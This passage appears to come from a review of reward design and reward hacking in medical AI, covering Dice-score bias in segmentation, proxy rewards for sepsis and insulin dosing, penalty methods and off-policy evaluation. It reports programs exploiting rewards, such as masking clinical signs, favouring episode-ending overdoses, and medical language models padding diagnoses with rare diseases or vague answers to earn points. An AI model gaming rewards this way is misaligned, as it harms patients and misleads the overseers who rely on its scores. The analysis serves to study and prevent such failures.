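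Bertels, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias of soft Dice optimized segmentation maps*, found the same pattern in simulations. They surrounded a core that was certain to be lesion with an uncertain ring, which they treated as one region or divided into 4 or 16 independent ones. When the ring was a single region, including it raised the expected Dice score only if its probability of being lesion was above 0.5. With more regions the threshold fell, and it fell further when the ring was larger. They consider several regions more realistic, because doubt about one side of a tumour is largely independent of doubt about the other. They therefore expected programs trained on Dice to draw lesions too large.

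### Volume errors in practice

Bertels and colleagues tested this by training networks on four tasks, using either cross-entropy or soft Dice, a version of the Dice score calculated from probabilities instead of a finished mask. Two tasks, outlining molars on dental X-rays and brain tumours on MRI, involved little uncertainty because the experts had drawn their outlines on the same images the networks received. For the other two, which involved strokes, the experts had drawn their outlines on scans the networks did not receive.

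After training on Dice, the strongest network overestimated stroke lesion volume by an average of 6.5 ml in one dataset and 2.5 ml in the other, though only the first was statistically significant. It did not overestimate the volume of molars or brain tumours. Weaker models had much larger errors. On brain tumours, a logistic regression trained on Dice overestimated the volume by 276 ml and a small network by 20 ml, while the strongest network underestimated it by 4 ml. This fits the theory, since a weaker model's predictions are uncertain for more voxels.

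Switching to cross-entropy does not fix the volume bias if the doctor needs a mask. Adding up the probabilities gave nearly unbiased volumes, but when Bertels and colleagues made masks by keeping every voxel with a probability above 0.5, the strongest network underestimated stroke volume by 6.2 and 13.2 ml. In the earlier example, the same rule would keep 20 voxels when the expected volume is 39.

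A linear correction, fitted to the training data and applied afterwards, largely removed the bias. No significant bias remained except in brain tumours, where it shrank from −3.9 to −2.3 ml. The correction is useful if a doctor only needs the volume, for instance to follow a tumour's growth, but it does not change the mask that a surgeon or radiotherapist would work from.

Nordström and colleagues measured how large such errors can be when experts disagree, without training any networks. They used pelvic scans of 19 patients, with nine structures each outlined by five experts, and 1,018 chest scans with lung nodules outlined by four experts. They treated the share of experts who included a voxel as the probability that it belonged to the structure or nodule. They then calculated the mask with the highest Dice score and compared its volume with the expected volume.

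| Structure | Volume of the best mask for Dice, relative to expected volume | Volume of the best mask for voxel accuracy, relative to expected volume |
|---|---|---|
| Bladder | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Prostate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Neurovascular bundles | 1.27 | 0.78 |
| Lung nodules | 1.43 | 1.00 |

For organs with clear edges, the choice of score hardly affects the volume a program outlines. But the neurovascular bundles are thin strands of nerves and vessels beside the prostate, and experts disagree about where they end. A program that maximised Dice would outline them 27% too large, and a doctor trying to spare these nerves might then leave too much tissue untreated.

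The average for lung nodules covers ratios from 0.45 to 4. The formula gives a ratio of 4 when only one of four experts outlined a nodule. Each voxel in that outline then has a probability of 0.25. Marking all of them gives a score of 0.4, and 0.25 is above half of that score. If a designer instead rewarded a program against one expert's outline chosen at random, marking the nodule as that one expert did would earn 0.25 on average. Leaving the scan blank would earn an average of 0 or 0.75, depending on whether a correct empty mask earns 0 or 1. The designer's rule for empty outlines would therefore determine whether the program reports doubtful nodules.

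Both studies concern supervised training or theoretical optima. Rewarding a reinforcement learning program with Dice creates the same incentive, but the strength of its effect may depend on the program's actions and on how well it learns.

### What radiologists think of the masks

The faults above would matter less if Dice still agreed with doctors' overall judgement of a mask. *Are we using appropriate segmentation metrics?* (Kofler, Ezhov and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 15 radiologists from six institutions, who averaged ten years of experience. Each radiologist rated four masks for each of three views of 25 brain tumour scans, giving 300 ratings on a scale from one star (strong rejection) to six (perfect). They did not know where the masks came from.

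Kofler and colleagues compared the ratings with Dice and about 30 other measures and found only low to moderate correlations. Some less common measures correlated with the ratings more strongly than Dice did. The correlations were especially low for the enhancing tumour, the part that lights up after an injection of contrast agent. This part matters to doctors because its growth shows that the disease is progressing and surgeons try to remove all of it. In a smaller experiment, eight radiologists rated ultrasound masks of brain tissue, and the correlations were again low.

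The radiologists also preferred some of the computed masks to the human reference. A combination of seven algorithms received an average of 4.79 stars and the best single algorithm 4.71, while the reference outlines received 4.47. Masks chosen at random from all the entries in a segmentation competition received 4.04. A mask identical to the reference has a Dice score of 1, so a program that started with the combined masks and raised its score to 1 would produce masks the radiologists rated lower.

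Kofler and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many outlines averages out the random errors of individual annotators and retains only their shared habits. The radiologists said they had preferred masks that traced the contours more accurately. Errors in a reference limit what any comparison with it can achieve, and replacing Dice with a better formula would not remove them.

Dice may still be useful despite the low correlations. Most of the masks in the study were good, and a measure that separates good masks from bad ones can still be poor at ranking the good ones. Kofler and colleagues expect higher correlations in a sample with more bad masks. They also cannot tell how much of the disagreement comes from the measures and how much from errors in the reference. Star ratings do not measure clinical results either, since radiologists might give more stars to a smooth contour that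 makes no difference to treatment. A more direct test would be to give doctors masks with different Dice scores and compare correction times, the doses received by the tumour and nearby organs, or the doctors' decisions.

Kofler and colleagues then tried to train networks on objectives closer to the radiologists' judgement. They grouped existing error measures that behaved similarly, combined measures from different groups, and set the weights using a statistical model of the star ratings. They trained a network on each of the four resulting objectives and compared it with one trained on the usual mixture of Dice and cross-entropy.

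Kofler and colleagues judged the changes in Dice too small to count as an improvement. Three radiologists then rated masks for 50 patients and could hardly tell the new networks' masks from the old one's, though they again rated the human reference lower. The new objectives were mathematically similar to the usual mixture, which Kofler and colleagues note may explain the failure. The experiment also shows a practical difficulty with learning a reward from ratings, because the weights fitted the ratings of existing masks but a network trained with them did not produce masks that radiologists preferred.

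### The defence of Dice

Dice became popular partly because it ignores the background, which dominates the share of voxels labelled correctly when a lesion is small. Habit also contributed. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 why they had chosen their measures, and in 24% of the competitions the reason was common practice.

Training on Dice can also improve other measures, including the accuracy of volume estimates. In the brain tumour task of Bertels and colleagues, the strongest network's estimates of individual volumes were off by an average of 12.1 ml after training on Dice and 19.7 ml after training on cross-entropy. Dice training also gave smaller average errors in both stroke datasets, despite its tendency to overestimate volume. Bertels and colleagues conclude that modern networks are often good enough for Dice training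 to be acceptable even when the aim is to measure volume. A clinician who looks at one patient at a time may well prefer a small consistent bias to large errors in both directions.

Dice also works well when each scan contains only one or two lesions of reasonable size. Jaus, Seibold and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary Dice with an average over lesions in *Every Component Counts*. On head and neck scans with about two tumours per patient, each of the three networks tested scored almost the same under both methods.

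If Dice rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the mask is almost certainly more useful, at least for a single organ or tumour with clear edges. A rise from 0.88 to 0.91 may reflect only an annotator's habits, and a mask of several small lesions can score 0.98 and still contain a serious mistake.

### Would other scores make better rewards?

Researchers have proposed many scores that correct particular faults of Dice, most of them designed to judge finished programs. A score that works well for this purpose can still be a poor reward, because a program in training may learn to draw masks that no ordinary program would. The examples below are derived from the formulas, not from observed behaviour.

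*Surface Dice* is the share of two outlines' surfaces that lies within a set distance of the other outline. Ostmeier and colleagues suggest setting this distance to the usual gap between experts' outlines, so that a program isn't penalised for differences on which experts disagree. This is a sensible way to judge boundaries, and unlike ordinary Dice, it has a tolerance in millimetres that clinicians can discuss.

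Surface Dice does not reward further improvement once all surface errors are within the tolerance. For a spherical tumour with a radius of 10 mm and a tolerance of 2 mm, a mask with a radius of 12 mm gets a perfect score, although its volume is 73% larger than the tumour's. A hollow mask that covers only the outer 2 mm of the tumour also gets a perfect score, because its inner surface is within 2 mm of the tumour's edge, but it leaves out 51% of the tumour. Outside the tolerance, the reward is sparse, since a surface that is 3 mm off everywhere scores zero, as does one that is 30 mm off.

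The *Hausdorff distance* is the largest distance from any point on one surface to the nearest point on the other. It suits cases where a single large error is dangerous. But a program rewarded for reducing it learns only from its worst error, and one stray voxel far from the tumour can cancel the benefit of improving everything else. Researchers often use the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum. The program can then miss a small lesion without penalty if the lesion makes up less than 5% of the total surface. Jaus and colleagues saw this in a test with three spheres, where shrinking the mask of the smallest sphere barely changed the result.

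To give small lesions more weight, Jaus and colleagues assign each voxel of a scan to the nearest lesion in the reference, calculate Dice in each resulting region, and average the results into a per-lesion score. In the example of one large lesion and three missed small ones, the ordinary Dice score is 0.985 and the per-lesion score is 0.25. On full-body scans with about ten metastases per patient, the best network they tested had an ordinary score of 0.675 and a per-lesion score of 0.474. Two weaker networks changed places in the ranking, as one had an ordinary score of 0.416 and a per-lesion score of 0.280, while the other had 0.335 and 0.305.

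Computing Dice separately for each lesion's region and averaging the results reveals errors that ordinary Dice hides, but using this average as the reward could make a program report far too many lesions. Suppose the program has outlined a lesion of 1,000 voxels perfectly and is unsure about a separate spot of 10 voxels. If the spot is a real lesion, marking it raises the score from 0.5 to 1. If the spot is healthy tissue, it belongs to the large lesion's region, and marking it lowers the score only from 1 to 0.995. To maximize its expected reward, the program should therefore mark the spot if the probability that it is a lesion is above about 1%, compared with about 50% under ordinary Dice.

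Jaus and colleagues found in simulations that their score was generally more sensitive to false lesions than ordinary Dice. This is because a false mark lowers their score much more when the nearest real lesion is small. But it has little effect near a large lesion, and none in a region where the program has missed the real lesion, because that region already scores zero.

Giving every lesion equal weight can also lead the program to neglect the main tumour. With one lesion of 1,000 voxels and three of 10, outlining only half of the large lesion lowers the average score by 0.08, while finding a small one raises it by 0.25. The right weighting depends on whether the doctor wants to count metastases or plan an operation on the main tumour.

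Some scores count lesions as found or missed. *Panoptic Quality* treats a lesion as found only if the IoU between it and its mask is above 0.5. The score is the average IoU of the lesions found, multiplied by

found / (found + ½ · false + ½ · missed)

Suppose a program outlines one lesion perfectly and covers a second with an IoU of 0.45. The second mask counts as a false positive and the second lesion counts as missed, so the score is 1 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 0.50. If the program deletes the second mask, the score rises to 1 / (1 + ½) = 0.67. A program trained on this reward could learn to delete a partly correct mask that would have alerted a radiologist to the lesion.

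*Lesion Dice*, introduced in 2023 by a competition on brain metastases, counts any overlap as a match. This avoids the threshold, but Jaus and colleagues point out that a single large mask can then match several lesions at once. A program could therefore earn credit for two metastases by marking both and the healthy tissue between them.

No single score suits every task, and *Metrics reloaded*, by Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022), offers a procedure for choosing among them. More than 60 experts developed it through several rounds of surveys. The user first describes the task in a "problem fingerprint", which records properties such as the importance of exact boundaries, the size of the structures and whether a correct mask may be empty. The procedure then leads to a set of suitable scores, which for segmentation still include Dice and IoU, alongside measures of boundary accuracy.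 If the aim is to find as many separate lesions as possible, it leads to scores for detecting objects.

Rewarding a simple average of several of these scores may not remove their individual faults. The hollow mask described above has an ordinary Dice score of 0.66 and a surface score of 1, for an average of 0.83. A solid sphere with a radius of 7.9 mm leaves out about as much of the tumour and has the same Dice score, but its surface lies 2.1 mm from the tumour's edge. This is just outside the tolerance, so its surface score is 0 and its average is 0.33.

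A designer could instead require a minimum Dice score before the surface score counts. A minimum above 0.66 would rule out the hollow mask. It would also help to keep at least one suitable score out of the reward, because scores used in the reward cannot serve as an independent check on the finished program.

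## What does strong optimisation do to a reward that looked sound?

A proxy reward can correlate closely with patients' health in old records and still fail when a program maximises it. The records show that correlation only under the treatments doctors chose, and it may not hold if the program chooses different ones.

Suppose a doctor has three options in each time window. Doing nothing changes neither the proxy nor the patient's health. Treating the cause raises both by 5. Masking the sign, as a vasopressor can do by raising blood pressure while the organs get worse, raises the proxy by 8 and lowers health by 2. In the records, doctors treated the cause in 50% of windows, did nothing in 49% and masked the sign in 1%. The correlation between proxy and health is 0.92, which looks excellent. But a program that maximises the proxy will mask the sign every time, because that option raises the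 proxy most. The average change in health per window falls from +2.5 under the doctors to −2 under the program.

The correlation is a poor guide to this risk because it depends on how often doctors masked the sign. If they had masked it in 10% of windows and done nothing in 40%, the correlation would have been 0.42, and a researcher would have been suspicious. The program gains the same amount from masking in both cases.

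The damage may also appear late. Suppose training multiplies the doctors' probability of each action by e^(β · proxy) and rescales the results so they sum to 1. A larger β means stronger optimisation.

| β | Cause treated | Sign masked | Average proxy | Average health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (doctors) | 50% | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 8% | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 71% | 29% | 5.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 11% | 89% | 7.7 | −1.2 |

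Mild optimisation helps patients, because the program mostly learns to treat the cause instead of doing nothing, but stronger optimisation harms them. The proxy rises throughout, so someone who watched only the proxy would not know when to stop. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

### A reward that favoured ending the episode

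The best medical evidence comes from simulated patients, because researchers can let a program maximise a reward and then see what happened to the patient's health. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, trained programs to give insulin to 30 simulated people with type 1 diabetes, a third of them children and a third adolescents. Every five minutes, the program receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose. Nobody tells it when the patient eats. The reward is minus a risk score:

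risk(b) = 10 · [3.5506 · ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Here b is blood glucose in mg/dL. The formula printed in the study seems to contain a misprint, and this version gives the intended risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL. The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises faster below that level than above it, because low glucose can quickly lead to coma or death.

This is a sensible measure of danger, but it is seriously flawed as a reward because it is never positive and the simulation ends if glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000, which stops the penalties. Suppose a badly trained program leaves a patient at 280. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is −25 / (1 − 0.99) = −2,500. If an overdose instead takes glucose below 10 within an hour, with an average risk of 100 on the way, the total is only about −1,140. The program therefore gets a higher return for an overdose that would probably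 kill a real patient than for leaving the patient at 280.

Fox and colleagues countered this with a penalty of 100,000 for ending an episode at a dangerous glucose level. That is more than a program could accumulate in penalties by continuing, since even holding glucose at 10 forever would add up to only about 40,000. In a test on six patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures, in which glucose fell below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% to 0.2% of ten-day runs. Some of the failures without the penalty may have been ordinary dosing errors, so the drop does not show how often programs exploited the flaw.

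When Fox and colleagues adapted trained programs to new patients, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward, which makes the reward positive whenever glucose is between about 36 and 573. Continuing the episode then usually yields more reward than ending it.

Choosing which version of a program to keep is also a form of optimisation, and it caused similar trouble. When Fox and colleagues kept the final version from training, almost half of the test runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they kept the version with the lowest average risk over ten days of validation, nearly a fifth still did, because a version could have a low average risk and still let glucose drop dangerously on rare occasions. They cut the rate to 0.07% by first discarding every version that had let glucose leave the range from 30 to 1,000 during validation.

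With these safeguards, the programs had a lower median risk than a conventional controller (6.50 compared with 8.86), and the median time spent with low glucose fell from 1.98% to 0.73%. Time with high glucose rose slightly, from 24.7% to 26.2%, an expected trade-off when the score penalises lows more heavily. A flawed reward can still produce a useful policy in simulation if the designers find the flaw and correct it.

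### What happens as programs become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable programs exploit faulty rewards more. They used four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to Covid-19, an Atari game and the glucose simulator. They wrote nine proxy rewards, trained programs on each, and measured the results with a separate "true" reward. They increased capability mainly by enlarging the neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

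The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour. In one traffic task, the program controlled a car joining a motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all cars instead of the average journey time. Smaller networks merged the car, but larger ones stopped it on the slip road so that the more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived. Testing only the smaller networks would not have revealed this problem.

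Factors other than size also lowered the true reward. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration did so while leaving the proxy roughly unchanged. In the Atari game, longer training on one proxy first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward, much as in the masking example.

Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated, even in programs that exploited the proxy. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, but still high. This supports the worked example's warning against relying on correlation. A proxy can also work well, however. In another version of the Atari game, which rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible, larger networks flew more skilfully and scored more points.

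In the glucose task, the proxy reward was based on the patient's health risk, while the "true" reward was based on the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose further but gave more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, and found that the larger network's treatment cost more overall. At those prices, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, which would last a simulated patient between 70 and 264 days. The larger network must have used more extra insulin than that for each visit it prevented.

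Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient who would choose the cheapest treatment. The reward leaves out cost, which matters to that patient, but many doctors would prefer the larger network's treatment. The result is evidence about the effect of leaving an aim out of the reward, and much weaker evidence that optimising a health measure damages health.

### When can a program exploit a proxy?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In symbols, for some policies π and π′,

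J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected return. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true return.

This condition is extremely hard to meet. Suppose full recovery is worth 100 to patients, survival with a disability 80 and death 0, while the proxy assigns them 100, 50 and 0. The proxy ranks the three outcomes correctly. Now suppose that every patient survives with a disability under one policy, while under another 60% recover fully and 40% die. The first policy has the higher true return (80 against 60), but the second has the higher proxy return (60 against 50), so optimising the proxy would select the second. To rule out every such reversal, the designer would have to set the proxy's value for survival with a disability to exactly 80.

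Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a program may choose among all policies, including those that pick actions at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. Restricting the choice to policies that score near the maximum on the proxy does not help. If the set of policies is finite, other unhackable proxies always exist. Suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms, and either cleans a room or does not. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is unhackable, but rewarding it for only one is not, because cleaning that room would then score higher than cleaning the other two.

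The theorem does not predict that a program will find a harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which a program is unlikely to find and which would do no harm.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a hospital would want to know. It compares a program with a *base policy*, such as doctors' current practice. A proxy is *r-correlated* if, across the states and actions that occur under the base policy, its correlation with the true reward is r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs if a program optimises such a proxy and gets a lower true return than the base policy.

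The two definitions can conflict. If masking the sign raised health by 3 instead of lowering it by 2, a program that always masked would do better than the doctors' average of 2.5 but worse than one that always treated the cause. The proxy would be hackable under the first definition, but the program would not be reward hacking under the second.

### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues use their definition to show how far a program can safely depart from the base policy. Let ΔR and ΔP be the changes in true and proxy return relative to the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P the standard deviations of the two rewards under it. They prove that

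ΔR / σ_R ≥ (1/r) · [ΔP / σ_P − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The term χ² measures how much the new policy changes the mix of states and actions:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1

Here μ and μ₀ are the discounted shares of time that the new and base policies spend taking action a in state s. The result applies only if the base policy also visits every state-action pair that the new policy visits.

In the masking example, a policy that always treats the cause has χ² = 1/0.50 − 1 = 1. By the formula, the policy must improve health by at least 1.5, and it improves health by 2.5. A policy that always masks has χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. By the formula, health could fall by up to about 4.6, and it falls by 4.5.

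This suggests training on the proxy minus a penalty:

J_proxy − λ · √χ², with λ = σ_P · √(1 − r²)

With λ at 0.98 in the example, always treating scores 4.0, the doctors' policy 2.6 and always masking −1.7, so the program now chooses the right treatment. A more common penalty, the *KL divergence*, grows with the logarithm of the change in probability, so it penalises rare actions less than χ² does. It is 0.7 for always treating and 4.6 for always masking, compared with 1 and 99 for χ². The table of β values above shows the best policies under a KL penalty with a weight of 1/β. If that weight is too low, the program still mostly masks.

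Many systems penalise changes in the action chosen in each state but not changes in the states that result. Small changes in action can add up over a long treatment. Suppose doctors give extra fluid in half of the windows and a policy gives it in 60%, independently each time. Over 18 windows, the share of patients who receive extra fluid at least 14 times rises from 1.5% to 9.4%. Severe fluid overload could become much more common even though each decision looks almost normal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising changes in actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement. Their penalty also covers the states patients reach.

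They tested both kinds on the glucose simulator, but reversed the roles of the true and proxy rewards in Pan and colleagues' study. The true reward measured the patient's health, and the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. The base policy imitated a conventional insulin controller. The table gives the median true return of five training runs, in thousands, with the best penalty weight they tried. Higher (less negative) values are better.

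| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on states and actions | −48.9 |
| True reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy reward without a penalty led to far worse health than the base policy, although the proxy and true rewards were correlated under that policy. Penalising divergence from the base policy's actions prevented this harm but brought no improvement. A χ² penalty on divergence in both states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. The choice between χ² and KL mattered much less here than whether the penalty covered states as well as actions.

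A hospital could not easily repeat this success, because Laidlaw and colleagues identified the best weight by measuring the true reward. Only three of the seven weights they tried for the best method beat the base policy. The theoretical weight has the same problem, because it depends on r, which a designer cannot calculate without knowing the true reward. Intensive care records contain one survival result per patient and no true reward for each dose.

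### Imaging, surgery and medical language models

Well-documented cases of reward hacking in medical segmentation and surgical robotics seem scarce. In segmentation, most of the known risks were found by studying the reward formulas, as with the loop that earns a reward for every rise in Dice. *Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Spatio-Temporal Echocardiography Segmentation* (2025) describes a related risk in heart ultrasound. An outline a few pixels out of place can score well on Dice and still miss the anatomical structures. The system therefore uses one reward network to check landmarks such as the mitral valve and another to look for general anatomical errors.

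The second network also learns from the policy's latest outlines in every round of training. This is a sensible precaution, because a network trained only on old mistakes may give high rewards to new ones. The network still depends on correct examples of what counts as an error.

*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* (Shahid, Fatima and colleagues, 2026) reviews 220 studies and calls reward hacking a "persistent vulnerability". Most of its evidence comes from simulation. The review found no report of a reinforcement learning system operating autonomously inside a living person, so a lack of injuries is weak evidence that the rewards are safe. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification or evaluation aligned with regulations.

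Medical language models provide clearer examples. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), models added rare diseases to every case to earn points, or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many diseases. The researchers then penalised contradictions, as well as diagnoses that also matched closely related wrong answers. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) reports that a combined reward reduced two other faults in medical question answering, which the researchers call direct answer hacking and structural non-compliance.

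*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), a medical search system, shows how a small part of a reward can dominate training. One version of the reward added points for correct formatting whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily, while correctness fluctuated without a clear trend. When the designers gave format points only for correct answers, both scores improved. MedSAM-Agent, the segmentation program that operates a drawing tool, also earns format points regardless of mask quality. The risk there is probably smaller because training compares answers to the same image, so the format points cancel out once every answer has the right format.

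*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a catalogue of such cases, separates flawed rewards from training environments with too few constraints. The two faults need different fixes. If masking a clinical sign raises the reward, the reward is at fault. In Pan and colleagues' Atari game, the environment was at fault, because some programs found a bug that stopped the plane while the game continued. The environment was also at fault when simulated sepsis patients left intensive care while still on vasopressors, and changing the reward would not correct the simulator.

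### Does learning from doctors' records prevent this?

Designers of treatment policies can reply that these failures come from programs that were free to experiment. Sepsis policies learn offline from records, and many methods keep them close to what doctors did. In the masking example, a rule that allowed only actions doctors chose in at least 5% of windows would exclude masking, so the program would always treat the cause.

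This reply is good but limited, because the rule allows actions based on how common they are, regardless of whether they help. If doctors had masked the sign in 6% of windows and done nothing in 44%, the correlation between proxy and health would still be 0.61. The rule would allow masking, and the program would choose it every time.

The same restriction also blocks improvements. Suppose the rare third action is a better treatment that raises both the proxy and health by 8, and doctors again used it in 1% of windows. A designer caps how often a policy may choose each action at a multiple of the doctors' rate. The table shows the resulting average change in health when the program maximises the proxy.

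| Limit on any action | Rare action masks the sign | Rare action is a better treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the doctors' rate | 4.86 | 5.06 |
| 50 times the doctors' rate | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| No limit | −2 | 8 |

With the strict limit, masking does little damage, but patients gain almost nothing from the better treatment. Most of the benefit in that row comes from treating the cause more often, which doctors already did in half of the windows. A looser limit lets the program use the better treatment more, but also mask more. The proxy can't be used to choose between the limits because it rises by 8 in both cases.

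Laidlaw and colleagues note that offline methods guard against gaps in the data, whereas a faulty reward can be wrong even where data are plentiful. They think these methods might still prevent reward hacking but did not test this. Their result on action penalties is a reason for caution, because a sepsis policy that chooses treatments similar to doctors' in each window can still take patients into states that doctors rarely see.

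## Can a faulty reward be found before patients are treated by it?

Researchers usually check a learned policy with off-policy evaluation, which uses records of doctors' past treatment decisions to estimate how much reward the policy would earn. This can show that a policy would earn less than its designers expected, but not that they rewarded the right thing. Finding a faulty reward requires other checks, most of which also depend on how well the old records predict the effects of new treatment.

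### Reweighting the records

Reweighting gives each patient a weight, ρ, which is the product over all windows of the new policy's probability of giving the recorded dose divided by the doctors' probability. *Weighted importance sampling*, the version behind the AI Clinician's results, then averages the patients' returns, G, using these weights:

V = Σ ρᵢGᵢ / Σ ρᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients biases the estimate slightly but keeps it between the lowest and highest returns in the records.

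Suppose there are two windows and two possible doses, A and B. Doctors give A 30% of the time, and the new policy gives it 90% of the time. A typical group of 100 patients would look like this:

| Doses received | Patients | Weight of each patient | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A both times | 9 | 9 | 81% |
| One of each | 42 | 0.43 | 18% |
| B both times | 49 | 0.02 | 1% |

One more death among the first nine patients would lower the policy's estimated survival rate by nine percentage points. The *effective sample size*, (Σρ)² / Σρ², is 14 here, which means the estimate is about as precise as one from 14 equally weighted patients.

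With the same probabilities and 18 windows, an effective sample of one would require about 64 million patients. If doctors already gave A 80% of the time, however, 100 patients would give an effective sample of 34 after 18 windows. Reweighting therefore works best for policies that differ little from what doctors already do.

The doctors' probabilities are also estimates. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of the field, found that in sepsis records the largest errors tended to occur where the estimated probability was small, which is also where patients' weights are largest. If doctors gave a dose 2% of the time and the estimate is 1%, the patient's weight is twice what it should be. Luo and colleagues tried a standard correction for overconfident or underconfident probabilities, but it made the most extreme weights larger.

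### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* estimates the new policy's action values from the recursive rule

Q(s, a) = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where the policy under evaluation chooses the next action, a′. The rule used in training takes the maximum over all actions instead. The calculation starts with Q at zero and repeats two steps until the values settle:

1. For each recorded window, add the reward to γ times the current Q of the next state, averaged over the doses the new policy would give there.
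2. Train a model, usually a neural network, to predict this total from the state and the dose.

The policy's estimated value is the average Q over the patients' first states, with the first dose chosen by the new policy.

Suppose that in the final window, 90% of stable patients who received a low dose survived, as did 60% of patients in shock who received a high dose. The new policy would give the same doses. If a high dose in the previous window leaves half of the patients stable and half in shock, its value without discounting is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.75. The method joins parts of different patients' stays, so no patient needs to have received the new policy's whole course of treatment. But if the patients who received the high dose were healthier in a way the state does not include, 0.75 is too high. For doses that hardly anyone received, the network has to extrapolate from other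 data.

Some researchers skip this step and report the Q values that the program learned in training. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) found that these values were 5 to 131 times as high as the estimates from the skipped step, across about 450 training runs on stroke records. Rhee also cites a comparison by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies much more accurately than the values from training did (rank correlations with true performance of 0.89 and below 0.3, respectively).

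### A high score for the wrong goal

Both methods take the reward as an input, and neither tests it. For example, the treatment that masks a clinical sign raises the proxy but harms the patient. With unlimited records and no estimation error, both methods would correctly find that always masking the sign earns a reward of 8 per window, compared with 2.6 for the doctors, and would therefore rank the harmful policy higher.

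*DeepEN* (2025), a system that plans tube feeding in intensive care, combines fitted Q-evaluation with reweighting in a doubly robust estimate and checks whether higher predicted returns go with lower mortality. This check could expose a reward unrelated to survival. But it tests the relationship only under the treatments doctors gave, so the proxy in the masking example would pass.

Designers also cannot choose between two rewards by comparing the returns of the policies trained on them. Tan and colleagues call this comparison "ill-posed". A return of 12 on a scale of ±15 and a return of 80 on a scale of ±100 measure different things.

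A better test is to score every policy on the same outcome, survival, which can replace the training reward in either method. If a policy trained on SOFA and lactate earned more of that reward than the doctors did but had a lower estimated survival rate, researchers would have good reason to suspect the reward. But with an effective sample of 14 patients and a survival rate of 80%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so the test would miss all but the largest harms.

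### Random doses that beat the doctors

An evaluation method should at least rank doctors above a program that picks doses at random. Luo and colleagues checked this on sepsis records from the Boston database. They ran 17,550 evaluations, covering every combination of ten policies, nine measures, 13 patient groups, three rewards and five random seeds. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning, and one was trained by supervised learning to imitate doctors. The other five followed simple rules, such as giving random doses, no drugs or the highest doses.

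The results below use a reward that penalises a high early-warning score, a measure of how abnormal a patient's vital signs are, and subtracts 1 for a death. Returns closer to zero are better, and the doctors' was −4.39. DQN and CQL are two of the reinforcement learning methods.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | The same, with resampled patients | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
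| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −4.62 | −0.36 |
| DQN | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |

Random doses scored better than both the doctors and CQL under weighted importance sampling. The best score, −3.78, came from a simple rule that almost never chose the same dose as the doctors.

The doubly robust estimates are even less believable. A policy that imitates doctors should score close to −4.39, but its estimate is −0.36. Giving everyone the highest doses ranks second of the ten policies. The evaluation is therefore faulty, but anyone who saw only the DQN result would have taken it for a large improvement.

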